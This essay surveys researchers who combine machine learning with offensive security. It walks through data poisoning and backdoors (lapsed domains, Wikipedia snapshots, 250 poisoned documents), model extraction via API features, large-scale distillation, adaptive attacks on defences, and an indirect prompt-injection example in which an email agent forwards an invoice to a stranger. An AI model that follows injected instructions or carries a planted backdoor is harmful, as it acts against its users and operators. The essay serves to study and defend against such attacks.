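# Researchers who combine machine learning with offensive security

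## The attacks, and the two kinds of knowledge needed to study them

Adversarial machine learning studies how machine-learning models fail when someone is trying to make them fail. These models learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They now run chatbots, spam filters and fraud checks, and outsiders can attack them in ways that don't work on ordinary software. Offensive security is a broader trade whose practitioners attack computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses so that the owners can fix them. Attacks on AI systems involve both fields, and few people know both. A hybrid researcher is an expert in one field who knows the other well enough to research attacks on AI systems.

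Before today's chatbots existed, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* "What sorts of skills are required to undermine AI systems", how those skills are distributed, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build such systems. They listed these questions in an appendix of open problems, after a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and did not answer them. They noted that there were already many theoretical papers on the weaknesses of machine learning, but that systematic testing of systems in real use had only just begun.

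### From training data to an agent

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers) until its predictions fit that text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of computing power. Developers cannot read that much text, and they do not control the websites they collect from.

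In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. For instance, someone could buy a lapsed web domain that a training set still lists as a source, and post text there that leads a coding assistant to suggest insecure code. If the model misbehaves only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, the attacker has planted a backdoor. Part of the defence is routine security work. The publisher of a data set can supply a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes if the page does, and the downloader can check that each page still matches its hash. Hashes don't detect poison that was already there when the publisher took the fingerprint. Finding a few bad documents in a huge collection is a statistical problem, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may be very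 difficult.

After this pre-training, the developer tunes the model on a smaller set of good example answers and human ratings to make it useful and reduce harmful output. Attackers can poison this data too, because the answers and ratings may come from many outside contributors.

The company then puts the model behind a public interface, where customers send and receive text while the parameters stay on the company's machines. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour by sending it queries and studying the answers. For example, a rival might put a hundred thousand questions to a company's chatbot and train a cheaper imitation on the replies. Recovering the parameters themselves takes algebra. Suppose a model turns two input numbers into one output by the rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three queries are enough to work out all three parameters, since the input (0, 0) returns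 b, (1, 0) returns w₁ + b, and (0, 1) returns w₂ + b. A neural network stacks many such rules with non-linear steps between them, which makes the equations much harder to solve. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy is impossible in general and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive, though researchers have recovered parts of commercial language models through queries alone. The same taxonomy includes extraction from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that runs a model, a technique familiar to hardware hackers but not to most machine-learning researchers.

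Finally, a company may connect the model to other software through an agent, a program that passes the model's output to tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. Prompt injection is the use of instructions in a model's input to make it act against its user or operator. It is indirect when the instructions are in outside content, such as an email or web page. For example, a stranger sends an email with an instruction to forward the latest invoice, and an assistant asked only to summarise the inbox forwards it.

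The cause is a design in which data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database, which runs it as a command. Any penetration tester knows SQL injection and the defense against it, which is to keep commands and data separate. Language models had no established equivalent of that defense when the taxonomy appeared in March 2025.

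### What each profession knows

A machine-learning researcher knows optimisation, statistics and experiment design. Optimisation means adjusting many numbers at once to raise or lower a quantity. Its main tool is the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the quantity would change if each number were changed slightly. Training uses gradients to reduce a model's errors. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input to look for a small change that increases them. Statistics matters because a language model usually picks its words at random, so the same attack may work once and fail a minute later. Experiment design means having a comparison group, test cases not used to develop the attack, and enough trials to distinguish an effect from chance.

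A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a client's systems that ends in a report of what the tester found. It starts with rules of engagement, which set out what the tester may touch. The tester needs a feel for system boundaries, the places where one program accepts data from another or where a user's rights end, and the ability to turn a flaw at such a boundary into actual access, which is called exploitation. When the flaw affects a company's product, the tester usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing.

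Testers also insist on a realistic threat model, a description of the attacker that the work assumes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, define it by the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. The sender of the invoice email knows the victim's address and guesses that an assistant reads the mail. The sender can only send messages, and wants a document. The attack is worrying because such a weak attacker can attempt it. A white-box attacker, at the other extreme, can read all of the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers.

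The two professions' published work barely overlaps. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 69 papers about red teams in conventional security and 99 about AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI model or product on purpose to find failures before others do. None of the 69 described an attack on an AI component. All 99 did, but none reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Papers are an imperfect record of what penetration testers do, because they write mostly for clients, but publishing habits alone are unlikely to explain a count of zero on both sides.

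Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialism within traditional cybersecurity red teaming. Their opponents hold that AI differs in kind from software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues concede a point that gives this view some support. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, remain unsolved after more than a decade of work. A disclosure deadline is less useful when no fix exists. Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional security has long managed unfixable flaws, such as the Spectre weakness in modern processors, by making attacks harder and layering defences. This reply is convincing for something like the email agent, where an attack does its damage through mail permissions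 that a tester already understands, but less so for a bare model with no tools attached.

### How each goes wrong alone

A researcher who knows only machine learning can devise an attack that is mathematically correct but of little use to an intruder. For example, with a copy of a network intrusion detector, a model that flags suspicious connections, the researcher can compute gradients and slightly alter the recorded features of each hostile connection so that the detector misses nearly all of them. Real attackers cannot read a deployed detector's gradients, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out, and operators do not design such detectors for outsiders to query. The features also constrain one another, so a small change to their recorded values may be impossible in actual traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical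 Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) credits the slogan for this complaint, "Real attackers don't compute gradients," to Apruzzese and colleagues.

Grosse and colleagues measured the mismatch by asking 271 practitioners in 2023 what access outsiders had to their AI systems and comparing the answers with the assumptions of published attacks. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack on a model's inputs. For attacks that don't require the model's parameters, the share was 34.6%. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 had altered 10 to 30% of the training data and the other three had altered more. Fewer than 11% of the respondents drew 10 to 30% of their training data from public sources. Of 40 model extraction papers, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and about 12% of respondents allowed a number in that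 range. Respondents usually allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

These figures describe the conventional models of 2023, and the team did not send its questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Language models give attackers more of an advantage, because anyone can download a model with open weights and compute gradients on it. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks found this way also work on closed models, which users can reach only through an interface. The complaint about gradients therefore holds for a company's private intrusion detector but is doubtful for a public chatbot.

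A penetration tester who doesn't know statistics can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the tester tries the invoice attack on an email agent, and the agent forwards the document on the fortieth attempt. In a conventional test, one success proves there is a flaw, and the same steps will usually exploit it again. The company changes its system, and the tester sees another forty attempts fail and reports the flaw as fixed. But if the attack works one time in forty, attempts are independent and the change did nothing, the chance of forty straight failures is (39/40)⁴⁰, or about 36%. The tester would need roughly 120 straight failures to bring the risk of a false all-clear below 5%.

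The tester left out the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate alone can also mislead. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite meaning until testers state what counts as success, what range of attack goals their test cases represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. They liken careless use of the rate to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The way testers count attempts can also change the rate enormously. An attack that succeeds on 1% of single tries will succeed at least once in a hundred independent tries about 63% of the time, so two teams could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same system. According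 to Chouldechova and colleagues, probabilistic threat models that would prevent this confusion are common in research on machine-learning security but largely absent from AI red teaming.

### Two kinds of work that look similar

Using AI to hack ordinary software is different from attacking a model, because the model is the tool and the target is a web server or an operating system. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed AI-enabled cyber attack and defence as one field for red teaming and adversarial machine learning as another. Someone may be very good at getting a model to find bugs in code without knowing how to poison its training data.

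Guarding a laboratory's network is also a separate job. A model's parameters are stored in files, and a thief with an employee's password may be able to copy them. Preventing that takes access controls and monitoring. Model extraction tries to copy the model through its public interface, without breaking into the network. Vassilev and colleagues count software, networks and storage as part of securing an AI system, but reserve the term adversarial machine learning for attacks that exploit a model's statistical, data-based properties. A single incident can involve both kinds of problem. When an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, the weakness is in the model, but how much damage follows depends on the permissions an administrator granted.

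### What practitioners have said about their own knowledge

Early studies found people in industry unsure where that line ran. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire on their background, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning and six had a similar grounding in security. One interviewee, on hearing the word "backdoor", talked about tampered Python modules instead of hidden behaviour in a neural network. Another started out talking about altered inputs and ended up talking about access keys. About half doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. But the interviewees took a broader view than most research papers, which attacked one model in isolation. They tended to describe whole workflows, sometimes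 with several models in sequence.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning, while 17.3% reported all three. Nearly everyone who knew adversarial machine learning also knew machine learning, but fewer than two thirds of them knew security. This is partly because the team recruited among machine-learning practitioners. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so the 17.3% figure is not an estimate of how many could do research. Only five described a case of evasion or poisoning. In one of these cases, workers who feared automation sabotaged the labelling of training data.

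Later studies interviewed people who do red teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 participants in China and focuses on their daily work and how it is organised. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews across eight countries. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students, 14 described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and seven focused on safety or security. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited took part, so the sample represents red teamers in universities better than those in companies.

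*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two professions, but it is also the smallest study, with 12 professionals surveyed. It found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a pattern, were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two security measures and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two machine-learning measures. With so few respondents, the gap between 0.035 and 0.056 is weak evidence that the two backgrounds differ.

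None of the 12 mentioned capture-the-flag competitions as a way of keeping up with these attacks. In these hacking contests, solving a security puzzle yields a secret string that earns points. Kakkad and colleagues built two such puzzles around data poisoning and then gave them to 15 students, ten of whom specialized in information security and two in AI. Nine of the students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier competitions, and one had learned about adversarial machine learning. More of the students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated after the one-hour session than before it.

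## Three studies that needed both kinds of knowledge

Published attacks show what skills the work takes better than questionnaires do, because a paper describes the steps of an attack and sometimes records who carried out each one. Three lines of research from 2023 to 2025, on model extraction, data poisoning and the testing of defences, show in some detail where researchers needed security knowledge as well as machine learning.

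### One layer of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in query fees. No one had extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model before.

The attack depends on the last steps of a language model's calculation. The model computes a hidden vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, from the text so far. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, a table of parameters with one row for each token in its vocabulary, to give every token a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, scored 32,000 tokens from hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The length of the hidden vector is called the model's hidden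 width. Companies often keep it secret, and it gives a clue to the model's total size.

Take a toy model with four words and a hidden width of two. Its matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "dogs", (1, 1) for "run" and (2, −1) for "sleep". To score a word, the model multiplies the word's two parameters by the two hidden numbers and adds the results. With the hidden vector (1, 2), "sleep" scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Three prompts might give these scores:

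| Prompt | Hidden vector (invisible to outsiders) | cats | dogs | run | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that row C is twice row A plus row B. For "cats" that is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, and for "run" it is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. Any other prompt will also give a row that is a mixture of A and B, with different multipliers, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing rows one at a time until none is a mixture of the rest. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden width. In general, the table of scores is the product of the matrix and the hidden vectors, so its rank cannot exceed the width, and it equals the width once there are enough varied prompts.

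Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the stacked answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for the sharp drop from real variation to rounding noise. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048, the true width. They tested six open models, and their estimates were off by at most one on five. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 and traced the gap to the model itself, which uses only 757 directions at its default precision.

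Rows A and B of the same table, written as columns, are the toy model's matrix with its two columns mixed together. The outsider cannot undo the mixing, because a model with every hidden number doubled and every last-layer parameter halved would produce identical scores. The team proved that no attacker can remove this ambiguity, and recovered the layer except for the mixing.

A machine-learning researcher with good linear algebra could get this far alone. But no commercial interface the team knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A separate option, which programmers used to steer or constrain answers, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Each feature looked harmless, but by combining them the team could recover the hidden scores a few at a time. Security testers habitually look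 for permitted features that together reveal something forbidden. They also estimate the resources an attack needs, as the team did by counting tokens, which cost money, separately from queries, which run into rate limits. The team also worked out attacks on interfaces more restrictive than any they expected a company to offer, in case a first fix was too weak.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
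|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance for all five models and confirmed that the widths were right. The team left the two GPT-3.5 widths out of the paper at OpenAI's request. It also deleted the data and disclosed the attack to every service it knew to be vulnerable, and to several that were not. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the team had proposed was to refuse queries that use both features at once, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A company can weigh that remedy only if someone explains the mathematics to the people who run the interface.

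Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of knowing one layer, and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because non-linear steps get in the way. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren found the same flaw independently at about the same time, so more than one group already had the necessary mix of knowledge.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact extraction endangers developers more than distillation already does. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it becomes model extraction when a rival does it without permission. Theorists have continued to study exact copying. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), for example, examines whether an efficient algorithm can copy a broad class of simplified language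 models through queries. But the companies' complaints in 2026 are about distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Google complained the same month of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. In April, Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published information about such campaigns. Ofonagoro (2026) reported a further accusation in June, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) had issued a joint advisory on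 large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

These campaigns required none of the algebra. According to Anthropic, the laboratories needed people who knew what makes good training data. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade other answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. The laboratories also depended on resellers who could keep thousands of accounts running while Anthropic tried to ban them, a skill closer to fraud than to hacking. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

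Defenders need a similar mixture of knowledge. Accounts in the three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because each query looks plausible and the suspicious signal builds up only over many of them. Anthropic used ordinary security methods to trace the accounts, checking network addresses, payment methods and request metadata. But to recognise the purpose of the traffic, its staff had to know what a competitor would want to train on.

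The advice from the NSA, CISA and the FBI also draws on both kinds of knowledge. The agencies recommend watching accounts for abnormal use and sharing intelligence between companies, which are ordinary security measures. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make the copying less rewarding. It takes a machine-learning researcher to judge whether an altered answer would spoil a rival's training without spoiling the work of a wrongly suspected customer.

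Most of this evidence comes from the companies that say they are the victims, and outsiders can do little to check the attributions. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. The agencies' chronology is flawed because they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. Computer Weekly notes that the developers themselves are widely accused of stealing their training data.

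### Getting poison into the training data

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on data poisoning, and a very large share of them assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an attacker could actually do so. They worked at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the AI-security firm Robust Intelligence.

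They found their answer in lapsed web domains. A large image data set is usually a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads their own copy of the pictures. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Criminals had already exploited the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and of sites whose code other websites still loaded, to steal data or spread malware. The team observed that people who download a training set place the same trust in old addresses.

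To measure how much data an attacker could control by buying expired domains, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten data sets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked prices and found that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, would have cost $60.

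An old data set is only dangerous if people still download it, so the team measured the downloads. They bought six lapsed domains from each set, returned a "not found" error to every request and logged the traffic, which came to about 15 million requests a month. Because web crawlers also visit such domains, the team counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the set's images on the purchased domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in that set. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They searched two of the data sets for signs that somebody had already tried the attack and found none.

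A penetration tester could have done all of this and reported a weakness without knowing whether it affected a model. To find out, the team trained an image model on LAION-400M after swapping 1,000 of its pictures (0.00025%) on their own machines. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model put a particular picture into a wrong category the team had chosen, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene.

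The paper's other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use official snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month by going through its articles in a predictable order. A bad edit made just before an article's turn stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. The team made no edits themselves. They used past snapshots and edit records to estimate that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep the real share lower. Twenty-two of the other languages they examined were easier to poison than English.

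Following the conventions of the security trade, the team notified Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten data sets, six of which now come with hashes of the images. They also added a hash check to the download program responsible for about three quarters of the requests they had logged. However, a strict check discards harmless pictures along with the poisoned ones, because many web hosts resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of those still online. That loss would make someone who had to train on the remaining pictures hesitate to use the strict check, even though someone thinking only about security would recommend it.

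### How many documents it takes

Carlini and colleagues had shown how an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many poisoned samples it takes to attack a language model. Most of the team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

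In earlier studies, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption made larger models look safer, because they train on more text. For the largest model in the new study, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It is of limited use to an attacker, but the team could measure it during pre-training, whereas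 many backdoors show up only after further tuning.

Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but training on 250 did, about equally well at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and about 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. The poison was therefore almost 22 times more diluted in the largest model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

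They also planted a backdoor in a partly trained model from another family, making it switch its output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples in training, regardless of their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning after pre-training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German version. The team states that it has not demonstrated a complete attack.

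Taken alone, this is an expensive machine-learning experiment. Its practical importance depends on the premise that outsiders can alter the web pages from which developers collect text, for which Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' 2023 work. The two papers, more than two years apart, together supply both kinds of knowledge. Nicholas Carlini also combines them. He came to the subject through a doctorate in adversarial machine learning, and was the first author of the earlier paper and a senior adviser on the later one.

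### Twelve defences and a list of who did what

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Unusually, *The Attacker Moves Second* lists who was responsible for each part of the work.

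| Kind of attack | Who worked on it | Affiliation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Nicholas Carlini | Anthropic |
| Search | Chawin Sitawarin | Google DeepMind |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Milad Nasr | OpenAI |
| Human | Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie | HackAPrompt |

Three competing laboratories each supplied one of the automated parts, and HackAPrompt, which runs public prompt injection contests, supplied the human part. According to the list, others had narrower tasks. Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind advised on the search attacks, which drew on an earlier result by his colleagues Shuang Song and Abhradeep Thakurta. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, Schulhoff and Ilie proposed the human experiments. Kai Xiao of OpenAI and Andreas Terzis of Google DeepMind helped the laboratories work together.

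Nasr and colleagues explain why they wanted people as well as algorithms. In computer security, inventive humans find most of the best attacks, with software assisting them. In research on adversarial images, simple gradient methods broke defences far more reliably than any person could. On language models, automated attacks were slow and hard to tune, and skilled people working by trial and error often beat them, although many researchers had expected gradients to work as well as they had on images. The team concluded that testing a language model's defences is more like computer security than like the research on images, though they claimed only that humans were better at the time of writing.

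If they are right, a group made up only of optimisation experts will tend to overrate a defence, because it will not try the attacks an inventive person would. A group of contest winners might break the defence by hand, but could not easily repeat the test thousands of times or build an automated attack for the next developer to use.

### One person or a team

The two studies of training data list 9 and 13 authors, and the other two papers list 14 each. Nasr and colleagues' paper seems to settle the question in favour of teams over lone researchers, because a different specialist handled each of the four kinds of attack and nobody had to master them all.

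A list of contributions records what people did, however, and reveals little about what else they knew. It credits Carlini with the gradients, the most mathematical part, though he had also led the study that began with lapsed domains. According to their own list, Souly and colleagues split the work by experiment, as colleagues with similar training usually do, rather than into machine learning and security. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich designed and ran the main pre-training experiments. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute did most of those on the partly trained model and on fine-tuning. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute ran the earlier tests that led to the central hypothesis.

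Carlini co-wrote all four papers, Tramèr co-wrote three, and Nasr, Terzis, Daniel Paleka and Matthew Jagielski each co-wrote two. This overlap would be likely if such teams depend on a few people who understand both fields. It could also arise because several of them worked at Google DeepMind, or because researchers like to work with people they know. Four prominent papers are also a small sample.

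How easily specialists can divide the work seems to depend on its stage. Once a team has its question, one member can train models while another looks up domains and a third deals with the affected companies. Finding the question is harder to divide. In the extraction study by Carlini and colleagues, the rank argument needed the two interface features to work against a commercial model, and those features look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the last layer is narrow. Two specialists could have connected these facts in conversation, but only if one knew enough about the other's field to raise the subject.

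Once enough people know both fields, several of them seem to have these ideas independently, so the person who finds such an attack need not be a rare genius. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren found the extraction flaw on their own. In Nasr and colleagues' list of contributions, Nasr and Carlini are credited with proposing the project, but three people at Google DeepMind had independently suggested something similar. The strongest evidence for teams would be an attack found jointly by pure specialists from each field, with no overlap in their knowledge, but none of the four papers documents such a case.

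A study therefore probably needs a hybrid researcher at the start, but specialists can take over later. This is encouraging for a large laboratory, where one or two hybrid researchers can set the direction for a dozen colleagues. It helps a small consultancy much less, because two testers with a fortnight to examine a client's email agent have to find the question and answer it themselves.

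## From a doctorate in adversarial machine learning to a frontier laboratory

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the extraction and poisoning papers and the test of twelve defences, learned security before machine learning. His website lists a degree in computer science and mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013, and a doctorate there in 2018 under the security researcher David Wagner. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls spending the first half of his doctorate "getting really good at writing attack papers". The 2016 paper he was reflecting on made him well known. He and Wagner had known little about machine learning a year before it.

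Carlini may also have practised offensive security outside the university, though the evidence here is one forum comment. In the thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that Carlini had built a large part of Microcorruption, an online hacking game, including most of its interesting levels.

### An attack designed for one defence

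The 2016 paper was about adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a classifier. Defensive distillation, developed by a group at Pennsylvania State University, was one of the few defences that seemed to offer strong protection at the time. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel, two members of the group, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood a different attack, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient.

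An example helps explain why these attacks failed. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The last step of the calculation, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. This gives 88% for cat and 12% for dog. A small change to the picture shifts these probabilities a little, so an attacker can calculate which pixels to alter.

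In defensive distillation, the developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, the developer divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, and the network compensates by producing much larger scores. The division stops after training, so those large scores go straight into the softmax. If "dog" scores 200 and the other label scores 400, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero at the precision neural networks normally use. Small changes to the picture then leave the probabilities unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has nothing to follow.

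Defensive distillation did not remove the weakness, because the network's scores still varied with the pixels. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the scores before the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack worked on 96.4% of the test images of handwritten digits and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average.

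The longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), followed in August. Other researchers were inventing clever rules for choosing which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner used gradient descent, the ordinary method for training a network, to make this quantity as small as possible:

size of the change + c × penalty

The penalty stays above zero until the network picks the attacker's category. If the constant c is too small, the change is too slight to fool the network, and if it is too large, the picture changes more than necessary, so the attack searches for a value in between. It calculates the penalty from the scores instead of the probabilities, so the zero gradient doesn't matter. The two researchers built three versions, which measured the size of the change by the number of pixels altered, the overall difference between the two images, and the largest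 change to any one pixel. All three succeeded on every image, with or without the defence. They could fool one large image classifier with an invisible change that altered only the last binary digit of each pixel's value.

The Penn State results were accurate, since the defence did stop the attacks that the group had tried. But a real attacker will adapt the attack to the defence, so a tester has to do the same. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the old attacks failed and designed one that would not fail for the same reason. Security researchers routinely think this way, but finding the reason also required knowledge of machine learning, because it lay in the arithmetic of the softmax.

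Carlini and Wagner first sent the longer paper to a security conference, which rejected it. One reviewer told them, in effect, to try a machine-learning venue. By 2022, according to Carlini, the paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference.

In 2018 Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye showed that most of the defences against adversarial examples at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had only made existing attacks malfunction. Researchers were slow to learn from this. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Carlini described breaking a defence from a recent top security conference in an hour or two. The cause was again a softmax with a gradient of zero. When he sees a new defence of this type, he compares it with those he has already broken to find a matching pattern.

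Carlini also reads other people's results as an attacker would. If a defence raises a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from zero to 70%, its designers would consider that great progress, but Carlini would conclude that an attacker who tries four times will probably get through.

### Freedom to publish as a term of employment

Carlini went straight from Berkeley to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and later called it a dream job. Google then merged Brain into DeepMind. In March 2025, after seven years at Google, he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he blamed DeepMind's leadership for making it much harder to get security papers approved, though he praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He believed that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write it up for other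 scientists, without publicity or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to force his way through regardless of the rules.

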